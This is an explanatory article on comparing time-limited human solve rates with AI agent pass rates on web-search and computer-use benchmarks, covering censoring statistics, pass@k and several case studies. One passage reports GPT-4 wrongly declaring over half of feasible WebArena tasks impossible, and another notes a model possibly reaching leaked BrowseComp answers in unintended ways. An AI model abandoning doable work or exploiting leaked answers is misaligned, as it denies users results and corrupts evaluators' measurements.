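# Measuring the difficulty of AI agent benchmarks with time-limited human attempts and model accuracy

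## What is being compared when people and models attempt the same tasks

An agentic benchmark is a set of tasks that an AI model must solve by taking many steps with tools, such as searching the web or operating a computer. Its makers publish a model pass rate, the share of tasks the model solves. Some also recruit people to attempt the tasks and publish a human solve rate, the share that people answer correctly under stated conditions, often with a time limit. Readers compare the two percentages to judge how hard the tasks are. Using human performance as the reference for a benchmark's difficulty is usually called difficulty calibration. "Calibration" also has a separate meaning in machine learning, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy.

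In an invented example, the task is to name one of the later head librarians of a public library in a Baltic port, who had played football for the national team. The library opened between 1900 and 1914, and its architect also designed the town's swimming baths. Anyone given the name can check it in five minutes, because a football federation lists the player, an obituary in the local paper mentions the library, and a page about the building names the architect. Finding the name means searching in several languages across dozens of possible ports, and no single page contains all the clues. The searcher has to pick a clue to start from, assemble candidates, drop the ones that fail and notice when a line of search is leading nowhere.

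Benchmark makers often write such questions backwards, starting from a fact they have already confirmed. For *K-BrowseComp*, a benchmark of web-search questions about Korea, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) told their question writers to make each item hard to answer by direct search but easy to verify. They use the term "discovery difficulty" for how hard it is to find an answer when nobody has shown you the path to it.

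A pass rate also depends on how attempts are counted. Pass@1 counts one attempt per task, avg@k averages the results of k attempts, and pass@k counts a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. A model with a 50% chance of solving each question scores 50% on pass@1 and about 94% on pass@4 (1 − 0.5⁴, if the attempts are independent). People usually get one attempt per question, so pass@1 or avg@k is fairer to compare with a human solve rate.

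### Why a low model score is ambiguous

A model that correctly answers 20 of 100 questions like the one about the librarian scores 20%, whatever caused it to miss the rest. The answers may be hard to find, the questions may be broken or ambiguous, the model may have run out of budget, or the software around it may have failed.

Faulty tasks and graders are common enough to matter. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 150 agent runs that five web and desktop benchmarks had scored as failures. In 16 of them, the agent had done the task but the automatic checker rejected the work. In another 7, a fault in the task or its environment made the task impossible; one task required the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery data. In total, 23 of the 150 verdicts (15.3%) were wrong. The audit did not measure how often benchmarks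 pass runs that should have failed, because it sampled only recorded failures.

WebArena, a benchmark of errands on replica websites, has had more such scrutiny than most. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He and colleagues, 2026) reviewed every failed run of GPT-5.5 on 165 WebArena tasks. Its corrections raised the model's score by between 5.45 and 8.49 percentage points, depending on the setting. In the largest case, the number of solved tasks rose from 43 to 57, partly because the checker had rejected correct answers over their format. *WebChoreArena* (2025) found 75 annotation errors (including ambiguous wording) and 59 grading problems among 229 WebArena tasks, and estimated that scores would stall at around 80%. *Surfer 2* (2025), which presents a computer-use agent, corrected the labels of 71 WebArena tasks before testing on them. Other benchmarks have similar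 problems. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) assessed ten widely used benchmarks and put the error in agents' estimated performance at up to 100% in relative terms, enough to double a score.

A budget is the limit on an attempt, measured in minutes for people and in search calls, steps, tokens, minutes or money for models. Lee and colleagues allowed each model ten search calls per question. A model that would have found the librarian's name on its fourteenth call therefore fails, just like one that would never have found it.

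A model's score also depends on its harness, the software that gives it tools, instructions and limits. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive environments that a model must learn to solve by acting in them, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in another, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the score also reflects how many actions the model needs compared with a human baseline, so it is not a plain pass rate. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% in the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after each action. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* describes fixing this by keeping the reasoning and summarising old context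 instead of cutting it off. ARC Prize, which runs the test, reports the two kinds of result separately, on the grounds that a minimal interface common to all models and an interface with provider-designed features measure different things.

A single sentence in the instructions can also change a model's score. In *WebArena*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) told GPT-4 to stop if it believed a task was impossible, and it wrongly declared 54.9% of the feasible tasks impossible. Deleting that sentence raised its pass rate from 11.70% to 14.41%.

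When a person using a browser finds the right answer, this shows that the question can be answered, that its wording made sense to at least one reader, and that the grader accepts at least one honest solution. The harness could still be causing the model's failures, because only the model had to work through it. People look at a page and click on it, whereas WebArena's agents read a stripped-down text listing of the page's elements and issued one command at a time.

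### Three human roles

Papers use "human performance" to refer to at least three activities: writing a question and its reference answer, checking that answer by opening the cited pages and confirming each step, and finding the answer unaided, given only the question. Only the third shows how hard the answer is to find. The writer of the librarian question started from the librarian, and a checker is given three pages to read, so neither has to work through the dozens of ports. A near-perfect score from writers or checkers is therefore good evidence that the answers are right, but almost no evidence of how hard they are to find.

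K-BrowseComp checks its answers separately from testing how many questions people can solve. Contributors wrote 300 questions, each with an answer, the steps to reach it and source URLs, and Lee and colleagues then confirmed that public web pages supported every step. In the human trial, four native Korean speakers attempted 60 questions, half from this set and half from a machine-written one. They had 30 minutes per question and could use search engines but not AI assistants. They solved 9, and GPT-5.5 solved 26 of the same 60. This is an item-matched comparison, meaning that people and models attempt the same tasks. The low human score does not suggest that the answers are wrong, because each answer had been checked separately against public evidence.

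Even when people work unaided, their accuracy depends on the conditions of the attempt. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang et al., 2026) measured this effect for questions about images, where an experimenter can control the conditions closely. Participants saw each image either for 80 milliseconds or for as long as they liked, and read the question either before the image or only after it. Average accuracy on the same items ranged from 66.9% to 81.0% across conditions, and the gap reached 24 percentage points on one benchmark. Thirteen of 20 models beat people who saw the image only briefly, but six beat people who read the question first and had unlimited viewing time. The effect may differ in size for half-hour web searches.

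Kang and colleagues also audited 101 reports on image-question benchmarks and found that 52 gave no human baseline and one stated a time limit. Some published human scores were far higher than the new participants could reach. On V\*, a test of small details in large images, the published score is 98.95%, but the new participants reached 60.6% at best on a fixed-size display. As Kang and colleagues see it, the original score was meant to show that people could solve the tasks at all. It becomes misleading when a reader takes it for a measure of difficulty. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations in chemistry and biology, calls for details that would prevent this misreading: who the participants were, how the experimenters recruited them, what resources they had, and how their test differed from the model's.

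### The four combinations of human and model success

Crossing the two rates gives four cases. "High" and "low" are relative here, and no field-wide threshold separates them.

| Human solve rate | Model pass rate | Tempting reading | Rival explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | High | The tasks are easy. | The model remembers the answers and never had to search. |
| High | Low | Models lack an ability that people have. | The harness or the grader failed the model. |
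| Low | High | The model searches better than people do. | People ran out of time, or gave up, under a much tighter budget. |
| Low | Low | The tasks are very hard. | The questions are broken or ambiguous. |

When the human success rate and model accuracy are both high, a useful check is closed-book accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly without any search tools. *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023), which introduces a set of 466 questions for AI assistants, reports a mild case of memorisation replacing search. GPT-4 without any tools answered some questions for which people had needed a web browser, mostly because it had memorised facts required along the way. This can't be detected from the human score, because the people did have to search.

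The most newsworthy result is one where people do well and models do poorly. The human successes show that the tasks can be solved, but the models may still have failed because of a faulty harness, the software that runs them on the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% could easily have been mistaken for a missing ability if nobody had checked what the harness was discarding.

K-BrowseComp, in the third row of the table, set different kinds of limits for people and the model. Each person had thirty minutes per attempt, and 44 of the 51 human failures occurred because time ran out before the person submitted an answer. GPT-5.5 was instead limited to ten search calls. No one knows how to equate ten search calls with thirty minutes of a person's time, so the trial supports only the fairly narrow claim that GPT-5.5 finds more of these answers within its limit than one person does within theirs.

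When every person and model fails a question, it may be very hard or it may be unanswerable. Benchmark makers have an obvious interest in concluding that it is hard, but no number of failed attempts can show which it is. To find out, someone has to check the question against the evidence.

### Earlier practice, when people mostly succeeded

For WebArena, Zhou and colleagues built working copies of a shopping site, a forum, a code-hosting site and a store's administration pages, and wrote 812 tasks for them. Five computer science graduate students attempted 170 of these tasks, one from each of 170 templates. They completed 78.24%, taking 110 seconds on average. Their role was reasonably separate from that of the authors and an outside annotator, who had written the reference answers. The best GPT-4 agent completed 14.41%, but its rate covers all 812 tasks, so the two rates don't compare performance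 on the same set of tasks.

Recordings of the students' attempts suggest that most of their failures were their own mistakes and not the result of flawed tasks, even though their 78.24% success rate is close to the ceiling of about 80% that *WebChoreArena* later estimated. In half of the failures, the students misread the request (giving a distance when the task asked for a travel time, for instance) or left an answer or a form incomplete. In the rest, they strayed further from what the task asked.

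GAIA reported a wider gap, with people at 92% and GPT-4 at 15%, even though the experimenters chose GPT-4's plugins by hand for each question. People took from 6 minutes for the simplest questions to 17 for the most complex. The 92% comes from the stage at which Mialon and colleagues validated the questions. Two new annotators answered each question independently. If both agreed with the writer, the question stayed; otherwise it was repaired or removed. Only 68% survived unchanged. The annotators did search for the answers themselves, but this procedure favours a high human score because their answers also decided which questions remained, and writers had already been told to keep questions answerable in a reasonable time. GAIA's three difficulty levels have a related weakness because they are based on the number of steps and tools the question writers used, which reflects the length of a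 known solution more than the difficulty of finding it.

GPQA (2023), by David Rein and colleagues, is a multiple-choice test in biology, physics and chemistry. It is not an agentic benchmark, but its human study focused on unaided web search. According to Steel's *General reasoning benchmark*, skilled non-experts scored only 34% after searching the web for over half an hour on average, while experts in the subject scored 65%. Guessing among the four options yields 25%. Together, the human scores show that the questions have defensible answers that are hard to find with a search engine. Models have since outscored both groups. UK AI Security Institute's *GPQA* lists Gemini 3 Pro at 92.9% in December 2025 on the 198-question Diamond subset, with an expert baseline of 69.7%. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* lists 65% beside the same subset, although that score was measured on a different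 set of questions.

Search benchmarks then became too hard for most people as well, beginning with OpenAI's BrowseComp (2025), whose questions most human testers could not answer within two hours. In WebArena and GAIA, a high human rate showed that the tasks were fair, so the model's low rate could be treated as the finding. A low human rate can't show this. GPQA could accept low scores from non-experts because it also had experts to show that its questions were fair. A question about an obscure librarian has no experts, so search benchmarks need checkers to confirm that the answer is correct and unaided searchers to show that it is hard to find.

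When people fail tasks, their results also have ambiguities that previously affected only the model's score. A person may have failed because they had too little time, stopped trying, or were given a question that no one could answer. If someone has found nothing after thirty minutes, the experimenter learns only that the search would have taken them longer than that, if they could have finished it at all. Statisticians call this a censored observation.

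## What a solve rate under a time limit measures

Let T be the time a solver needs to find the right answer to a task, with T infinite if the solver would never find it. F(t) is the probability that the solver has found the right answer by time t, or P(T ≤ t). F(t) starts at zero and never falls. It levels off below 100% if some solvers would never find the answer.

A study that stops everyone after B minutes and counts the correct answers estimates F(B), a single point on this curve. If the experimenters also record when each answer arrived, they can estimate the curve before B. They still don't observe the curve after B, so readers have to guess how people would do with twice the time.

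Computer scientists face the same problem with randomized search programs, whose running time varies between runs. Hoos and Stützle (2013), in *Evaluating Las Vegas Algorithms*, recommended estimating the whole curve of success rate against time, which gives the median time and the success rate at any limit. Their example shows why the average time is a poor substitute. A program takes 100 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 100 seconds, and its user wants a 99% chance of success. A user who knows only the average must allow 10,000 seconds. Knowing the standard deviation as well reduces this to 1,100 seconds, and knowing that the curve is exponential reduces it to 460.

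The curve can be estimated for people too. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) estimated it for AI models controlling a robot arm and for people operating the same arm remotely. Both moved objects from one bin to another, and the best model took about seven times as long per object as the people did.

### When the limit decides which task is harder

In an invented example, 40% of people find the answer to task A within 15 minutes and the rest never find it. Everyone eventually finds the answer to task B, at times spread evenly between 30 and 150 minutes, so F(t) = (t − 30)/120 over that range.

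| Time limit | Solve rate on task A | Solve rate on task B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 minutes | 40% | 0% |
| 60 minutes | 40% | 25% |
| 78 minutes | 40% | 40% |
| 120 minutes | 40% | 75% |
| 150 minutes | 40% | 100% |

B looks harder than A under a 30-minute limit but easier under a two-hour limit. Nobody could predict this reversal from the 30-minute results alone, because a task with F(30) = 0 might be one that nobody will ever solve.

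Hoos and Stützle measured such a crossing between two programs working on the same problem. One program's success rate rose quickly but stalled at about 9%. The other's kept climbing and overtook it after about 120 steps, so which program did better depended on the cutoff.

Two tasks with the same untimed solve rate can have different solve rates under a time limit. *Diffusion limit of the 2PL model* (Majumdar and Bhaktha, 2026) analyses the answers of 500 Canadian students to 12 mathematics questions from PISA, the international school assessment. About 70% of the students got full credit on each of two questions, but the median time was 38 seconds on one and 153 seconds on the other. A one-minute limit would have stopped most students before they finished the slower question.

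A benchmark's overall curve is an average over many tasks, so it can mislead about individual ones. Suppose a searcher's chance of success in the next minute stays constant on every question, but is high on some questions and low on others. People solve the easy questions early, so the average curve flattens as mostly hard ones remain. A reader might mistake this for searchers tiring or getting stuck. Hoos and Stützle found this effect in a set of 100 logic problems, where the average curve suggested an ideal time to give up and restart even though no individual problem had one.

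### Speed tests and power tests

*Are Speeded Tests Unfair?* explains how psychologists who design tests distinguish power, speed and "speeded" tests. A power test gives people enough time for every item and scores them on correctness. A speed test has more easy items than most people can finish and scores how many each person completes. A speeded test mixes the two, because most people run out of time but the score still depends on correct answers. A hard search question with a thirty-minute limit is a speeded test.

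Power concerns the level at which F flattens out. In *Ability, motivation, and speed*, Thurstone (1937) defined a person's ability as the difficulty at which they would have an even chance of completing a task given unlimited time. He held that motivation affects the speed of mental work but not the level it reaches. If that is right, more motivated searchers would have a higher F(30) but the same eventual solve rate.

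Tijmstra and Bolsinova (2018) argue in *On the Importance of the Speed-Ability Trade-Off* that a time limit that forces people to hurry is part of what the test measures. People differ in how much accuracy they lose by hurrying, so changing the limit can change how they rank. On this view, the 15% that people scored on K-BrowseComp is a sensible measure of how well they search in thirty minutes, and it misleads only when readers ignore the time limit.

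People also adapt to the time limit. Someone with two hours for the librarian question might start by listing every Baltic port, while someone with thirty minutes might gamble on the most likely one. The share of people who have succeeded thirty minutes into a two-hour trial can therefore differ from the solve rate in a thirty-minute trial, so strictly speaking, each limit has its own curve.

Rushing can also make the scores noisier. In simulations by Majumdar and Bhaktha, 10 items gave better estimates of ability than 20 items answered on about half as much evidence. They infer that a strict time limit may reduce precision more than shortening the test would. So an experimenter with a fixed number of participant-hours might do better to ask fewer questions and allow more time for each, although the simulations modelled ordinary test items, not half-hour searches.

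### Bounds from unanswered attempts

Suppose that people make 100 attempts under a thirty-minute limit, and 25 end with a correct answer, 10 with a wrong one and 65 with no answer. The 65 unanswered attempts are censored. The eventual solve rate could be anywhere from 25%, if none of them would have succeeded with more time, to 90%, if all of them would have. This range assumes that wrong answers stay wrong. If people might have corrected them, the upper bound is 100%.

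The range is just as wide in practice. On K-BrowseComp, people solved 9 of 60 questions and ran out of time on 44. Even if they would never have solved the other seven, the eventual solve rate could be anywhere from 15% to 88%. Recruiting more participants under the same limit would not narrow this range, because it comes from the time limit.

A single published percentage reflects one way of scoring unanswered attempts and doesn't show the range of possible solve rates. Counting the 65 unanswered attempts as failures gives 25%, but dropping them gives 25 out of 35, or 71%. Educational testers use both conventions for questions that pupils never reached. According to Tijmstra and Bolsinova, PISA scores such questions as wrong, whereas the National Assessment of Educational Progress in the United States ignores them. Ignoring a question is easier to defend when the pupil never saw it. A searcher's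 failure after half an hour is some evidence that the question is hard, and dropping the attempt discards that evidence.

Peterson derived the general form of these bounds in 1976, according to *Bounds for the regression parameters in dependently censored survival models* (Willems, Beyhum and Van Keilegom, 2025). If we assume nothing about why attempts ended, F(t) is at least the share of attempts that had succeeded by time t, and at most the share that had ended by then for any reason. These are the tightest bounds the data allow without further assumptions.

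The general form matters when people may quit early. Suppose that 40 of the 65 people without an answer searched for the full thirty minutes and 25 gave up sooner. The 40 did not solve the task in thirty minutes, but the 25 might have if they had continued. If wrong answers again count as final, the chance of solving the task in thirty minutes of actual searching is therefore between 25% and 50%. The observed 25% describes people working under that study's stopping rule, the instruction on when a participant may or must give up.

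### The Kaplan–Meier estimate

Medical researchers usually deal with censoring through the Kaplan–Meier estimate. For each moment tᵢ at which somebody succeeds, take the number dᵢ who succeed and the number nᵢ who were still working just before. The fraction 1 − dᵢ/nᵢ is the share of those still working who remain without an answer. Multiplying these fractions together for all such moments up to t gives the estimated share of people without an answer at t:

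F(t) = 1 − Π (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ)

Suppose ten people start a search. Two succeed after 10 minutes, four quit after 15, two more succeed after 20, and the last two are still searching at 30. After the first two successes, 8/10 are without an answer. Four people are still working at 20 minutes and half of them succeed, so the estimated share without an answer falls to 8/10 × 2/4 = 40%. The estimate of F(30) is therefore 60%, although only four of the ten people found an answer.

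The additional 20 percentage points come from assuming that the quitters would have done as well as those who stayed. *A survival guide for drug survival studies in dermatology* describes how this assumption can fail in medicine. Patients whose drug is not working may be likelier to change hospital, so those who drop out of the records differ from those who remain. Searchers may have a more direct reason to leave, which is that they expect to fail. If they quit for this reason and are any good at judging their chances, the quitters were less likely to succeed than the stayers and the estimate is too high. If none of the four quitters would have succeeded, the true figure would be 40%, the lower of Peterson's bounds of 40% and 80%.

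Statisticians can partly correct for this by giving more weight to the stayers who most resemble the quitters. But the weighting can use only recorded characteristics, and a browser log does not show whether a person had run out of ideas.

Wrong answers need to be treated separately from timeouts. Ranstam and Robertsson (2010), in *Statistical analysis of arthroplasty register data*, imagine five patients with hip replacements, of whom three need a second operation and two die without one. Kaplan–Meier puts the risk of a second operation at 100%, although only 60% of the patients had one, because it treats the dead as if they would have gone on to need the operation. Treating a submitted wrong answer as censored makes the same mistake. Arkhangelskiy avoids this mistake for robots by censoring runs that time out but assigning an infinite success time to runs in which an object is lost outside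 the workspace.

If nobody quits before the deadline and wrong answers count as infinite solve times, the Kaplan–Meier estimate of the solve rate at any time up to the deadline is the share of people who have succeeded by then. The method can't estimate a two-hour solve rate from a thirty-minute trial, because it has no data after the deadline.

### Modelling speed and accuracy together

Going beyond the deadline takes a model of how people work. The best-known joint model comes from van der Linden, in *A Hierarchical Framework for Modeling Speed and Accuracy on Test Items*. It gives each person an ability θ and a speed τ. Ability determines the chance of a correct answer, through a standard model from item response theory, which relates that chance to the person's ability and the item's difficulty. Speed determines R, the time the person takes to submit any answer, right or wrong:

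ln R ~ Normal(ξ − τ, σ²)

Here ξ measures how time-consuming the item is and σ² how much the times vary. Across the population, ability and speed may be correlated. For one person with a given ability and speed, the model treats correctness and time as independent, so the chance of submitting a correct answer by a deadline B is a product:

P(correct by B) = P(correct) × P(R ≤ B)

A student with a 70% chance of getting an item right and a median time of 153 seconds would have a 35% chance of answering correctly within 153 seconds, assuming the student doesn't speed up because of the deadline. Tijmstra and Bolsinova explain that the correlation between speed and accuracy across people can't be used to estimate how much accuracy someone would lose by speeding up. More able people may also work faster, even though each of them would lose accuracy by hurrying. To measure that loss, an experimenter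 has to observe the same person at several speeds.

Assuming that time and correctness are independent is risky for hard tasks. One of the PISA questions asked students to write their own answer about population pyramids. Majumdar and Bhaktha looked at the students whose estimated ability was below the question's difficulty and excluded the fastest fifth of responses. Among the remaining responses, 10.4% of the quicker ones earned full credit, compared with 35.2% of the slower ones. Hard searches probably behave similarly, since people can guess wrong at any time but can't give the right answer until they find the page. The model also implies that everyone would eventually submit an answer, which can't be checked for people who were still searching at the deadline.

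### Budgets and repeated attempts by models

An AI model has the same kind of curve, where F(b) is its pass rate within a budget of b search calls, tokens or dollars for a given harness. K-BrowseComp's limit of ten calls gives one point on GPT-5.5's curve, and its thirty-minute limit gives one point on the human curve.

A model can also use its budget to restart from scratch. If the k attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, its pass@k on one task is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Restarting can work better than persisting. Hoos and Stützle calculated that the program that stalled at 9% would solve the problem roughly 24% faster than the other program if it were restarted about every 57 steps. A person can't restart in this sense, because they remember the first attempt.

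The formula holds for one task, with that task's own p. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) gives an example in which an agent succeeds 20% of the time on three-quarters of the tasks and 80% of the time on the rest, for an average of 35%. With p = 35%, the formula predicts that four attempts will solve 82% of tasks, but applying it to each kind of task and then averaging gives 69%. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) shows that any error from using average difficulty is an overestimate of what repeated attempts achieve. In the extreme case, a model that always solves half the tasks and never solves the others has a 50% pass rate however often it tries.

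Since nobody knows p exactly, evaluators estimate pass@k from n attempts at a task, of which c succeed. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) uses an estimator from Chen and colleagues (2021):

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, so the fraction is the share of possible selections that contain no success. With 2 successes in 10 attempts, the estimate of pass@4 is 1 − 70/210, or 67%. Using the observed 20% success rate in the formula for independent attempts gives 59%, and on average this method underestimates pass@k. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) proves that an unbiased estimate requires at least k attempts.

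### Chance and repeated participants

Human studies are small, so their solve rates need error bars. For x successes in n independent attempts, with p̂ = x/n, the Wilson interval is

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For the 9 successes in 60 on K-BrowseComp, it runs from 8% to 26%. For GPT-5.5's 26 in 60, it runs from 32% to 56%. The simpler textbook interval, p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), breaks down on very hard benchmarks. If nobody solves any of 30 tasks it has zero width, as though the true rate were certainly nil, while the Wilson interval reaches up to 11%. Neither interval allows for censoring. They describe uncertainty about the thirty-minute solve rate, not the eventual one.

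When people and a model attempt the same questions, comparing two separate intervals wastes information, because some questions are hard for both. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends analysing the differences question by question when comparing two models, and the same logic applies to a model and a person. For right-or-wrong outcomes the usual method is McNemar's test. It ignores the questions that both solved or both missed, and uses only the number b that the person alone solved and the number c that the model alone solved:

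χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. When there are few such questions, an exact version of the test gives the probability that b + c tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as b and c.

K-BrowseComp's totals are enough to apply the test without knowing which questions each side solved. GPT-5.5 solved 17 more than the people did, so c − b = 17. If the model solved all nine of the people's questions, then b = 0, c = 17 and χ² is 17. If it solved none of them, then b = 9, c = 26 and χ² is 8.3. The gap is significant either way, so luck with the questions probably doesn't explain it, but the difference in budgets might.

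Smaller gaps take much more data to detect. Arkhangelskiy estimates that detecting a 5-point difference with a McNemar-type test takes 600 to 1,500 paired trials for each kind of object. Comparing the whole curves of time to success separated two pairs of robot models with 25 to 30 trials each. The reduction in trials depends on the shapes of those particular curves, but it is a good reason to record times.

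All these formulas assume that attempts are independent, but attempts by the same participant are not, because a person brings the same search skills, languages and patience to every question. Ranstam and Robertsson describe a similar problem in medicine, where one blood infection can ruin both of a patient's implants. A standard correction divides the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of attempts per person and r is the correlation between outcomes for the same person. If K-BrowseComp's four participants each made 15 attempts and r were only 0.1, the 60 attempts would carry as much information as 25 independent ones, and the Wilson interval would widen to 6–34%. Repeated runs by a model raise a similar problem. *evalci* (2026) notes that standard errors that account for repeated sampling of the same question can be more than three times the naive ones.

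Milletarì and Kundu separate the two sources of variation for a model that makes N attempts at each of M tasks. The variance of its average pass rate is (τ² + w/N)/M, where τ² is now the variance in success probability between tasks and w is the average variance between attempts at the same task. More attempts per task reduce w/N but not τ², so only adding tasks reduces the remaining uncertainty about other tasks. Likewise, giving four participants more questions improves the estimates for those four, but reducing the uncertainty about other people requires more participants.

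## Studies that give people a fixed time per question

### Two hours per question

For BrowseComp, OpenAI had people attempt 1,255 of the benchmark's 1,266 questions, with up to two hours for each. The question writers had worked backwards from facts they knew. *BrowseComp* (Ryan Lee, 2025) describes three checks on each question. GPT-4o, o1 and an early version of Deep Research, OpenAI's web-research agent, all had to fail it. The answer could not appear in the first few pages of Google results, and a second person had to fail to find it within ten minutes.

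The participants in the two-hour study had not written the questions they attempted and could not see the answers. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI's new browsing benchmark* reports that they solved 29.2% of the questions, and that 86.4% of those solutions matched the reference answer. So "solved" seems to mean that a participant submitted an answer, right or wrong. A model gets credit only for matching the reference answer, so the fairer comparison for its pass rate is the product of the two figures, about 25%.

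With so many attempts, chance adds an error of only two or three percentage points either way, if the attempts were independent. The time limit leaves far more doubt. *Benchmarking Browsing Agents* puts the share of questions that people abandoned at 70.8%, and nobody knows how many of those they would have solved eventually. If wrong answers are final, the eventual solve rate could be anywhere from 25% to 96%. (A later repeat with other people, in *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), found a solve rate of 30%.)

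The low human score is also partly due to how OpenAI chose the questions. The ten-minute check removed questions that a quick searcher could answer, and according to Galileo (2026), the writers reworked questions that people solved more than 40% of the time. A 25% solve rate on the resulting set is therefore a poor guide to how well people search in general.

Model scores have risen steeply since. In 2025, GPT-4o scored close to zero even with browsing, while Deep Research, which OpenAI had trained for this kind of task, reached 51.5%. Steel.dev, which collects published scores, lists GPT-5.5 at 84.4% in April 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 91.5% for that model in September 2026 and 90.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The highest figure in R&D World (2026) is 93.3%, for several agents running Claude Mythos 5 and working together; a single agent scored 88.0%. The human figure has not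 changed since 2025, so the whole change in the gap comes from the models and the budgets their makers give them, such as the limit of 10 million tokens per question for Claude Opus 5.

Some of the rise could come from leaked answers, since copies of BrowseComp's answers have appeared on public web pages. Anthropic looked for cases where Claude Opus 4.6 had reached an answer in an unintended way, found three that an earlier check had missed, and lowered the model's score from 83.97% to 83.73%. That correction is tiny, but the check might not catch a model that had memorised an answer during training and still ran searches before giving it.

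BrowseComp also provides rare direct evidence of how hard answers are to find. OpenAI ran Deep Research 64 times on each question and found some that it never solved. When OpenAI supplied the answers to these questions, the model could usually find evidence to support them. Most of these questions were therefore answerable from the web, but the model had been unable to find the answers on its own.

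Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoBrowseComp*, ran a second study with a two-hour limit. AI agents wrote the 800 questions, half in English and half in Chinese, based on facts that became public in 2026. Six evaluators attempted 100 questions each with a web browser and no AI assistant. They solved 22% and gave up on the rest after two hours. The failed attempts alone would have taken 936 hours, which helps explain why most human studies are small. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 46.2% in English and 38.3% in Chinese with up to 40 tool calls per question. Its closed-book accuracy was 9.0% in English and 14.0% in Chinese.

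The 22% counted as solved may include wrong answers, as BrowseComp's 29.2% did, because the solved and abandoned shares add up to 100% with no separate category for wrong answers. Some questions were also faulty. When human evaluators compared 400 questions with the evidence behind them, 87.8% passed every check. If those 400 are typical, faulty questions could account for at most about 12 percentage points of the 78% abandoned.

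### Thirty minutes per question on K-BrowseComp

K-BrowseComp's human trial was much smaller, but it is more informative than its size suggests because it compared people with a model question by question. Lee and colleagues randomly drew 30 questions from the human-written set and 30 from the machine-written set, and gave each question to just one of the four native Korean speakers. The participant had thirty minutes to submit one answer or leave the question blank. The researchers reused GPT-5.5's answers from the full benchmark run, in which the model was limited to ten search calls.

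| Outcome on the 60 questions | People | GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 9 | 26 |
| Wrong | 7 | 24 |
| No answer | 44 | 10 |

The model's lead comes from answering more often. People were right on 9 of the 16 questions they answered (56%) and GPT-5.5 on 26 of 50 (52%). The human figure is uncertain because it rests on only 16 answers (95% interval 33% to 77%), but these results don't suggest that the model's answers were more reliable. Subtracting a point for every wrong answer would leave people and GPT-5.5 with two points each.

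The published accuracy counts a wrong answer and a blank as equally bad, so a participant who was stuck after 29 minutes could guess without lowering their score. People still left 44 questions blank, while GPT-5.5 seldom declined to answer. The model's record is better for someone who wants an assistant to find as many answers as possible, but it may not be for someone who can't check the answers.

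People spent 22 hours searching for answers to the 44 questions they left blank. These questions are why the bounds on the eventual human solve rate are so wide (15% to 88%). To match GPT-5.5, people would have needed to solve 17 of the 44 (39%) with more time.

Splitting the results by who wrote the questions changes the picture considerably.

| Questions | People correct | 95% interval | GPT-5.5 correct | 95% interval |
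| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 human-written | 1 | 1–17% | 15 | 33–67% |
| 30 machine-written | 8 | 14–44% | 11 | 22–54% |
| All 60 | 9 | 8–26% | 26 | 32–56% |

GPT-5.5 clearly outperforms people on the human-written questions. McNemar's test gives a χ² of at least 12 no matter how the two sets of successes overlap, well above the significance threshold of 3.84. On the machine-written questions, χ² can't exceed 3, so the sample doesn't show that the model beats people. GPT-5.5 scored 26.00% on the full set of 100 machine-written questions, almost exactly what people scored on their 30.

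People also did better on the machine-written questions than on the human-written ones. If both sets were equally hard for people, the probability of a difference this large would be about 3% by Fisher's exact test, a standard comparison of two small proportions. The test assumes that the 60 attempts were independent, but four people made them all, so one strong searcher who happened to get several of the easier machine-written questions could account for much of the difference. Lee and colleagues say that the sample is too small to rank the two sets precisely by human difficulty.

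The paper describes the trial as a time-limited measure of discovery difficulty, and says that it does not show what people could do with unlimited time, help from others, specialised tools or the intended trail of evidence.

### Keeping only the questions that models fail

The machine-written questions had to pass a filter that the human-written ones did not. Lee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 a Korean web page and had it write a question by working backwards from something on the page. The agent then put each draft through three tests. First, it ran several searches and rewrote the question if the answer appeared in the results. Second, it gave another solver the question and the full page to confirm that the page contained the answer. Third, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash tried to answer the question by searching, and the draft passed only if both failed. The agent could revise a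 failing draft, up to four rounds in all. Of 268 candidates, 100 passed. At least one of the two models solved 66 of the rejected ones.

A filter like this makes a benchmark harder for models, but not necessarily equally hard for people. In a hypothetical example, a benchmark maker drafts 200 questions. Half are hard because they require reading a messy table, and people answer these correctly 50% of the time and models 20%. The other half are hard because they require a long search, and people answer these correctly 10% of the time and models 60%. Overall, models answer 40% of the questions correctly and people 30%. The maker then runs a model once on each question and keeps the ones it fails.

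| | Drafted | Kept | People's success rate | Models' success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Messy table | 100 | 80 | 50% | 20% |
| Long search | 100 | 40 | 10% | 60% |
| Average before the filter | 200 | | 30% | 40% |
| Average after the filter | | 120 | 37% | 33% |

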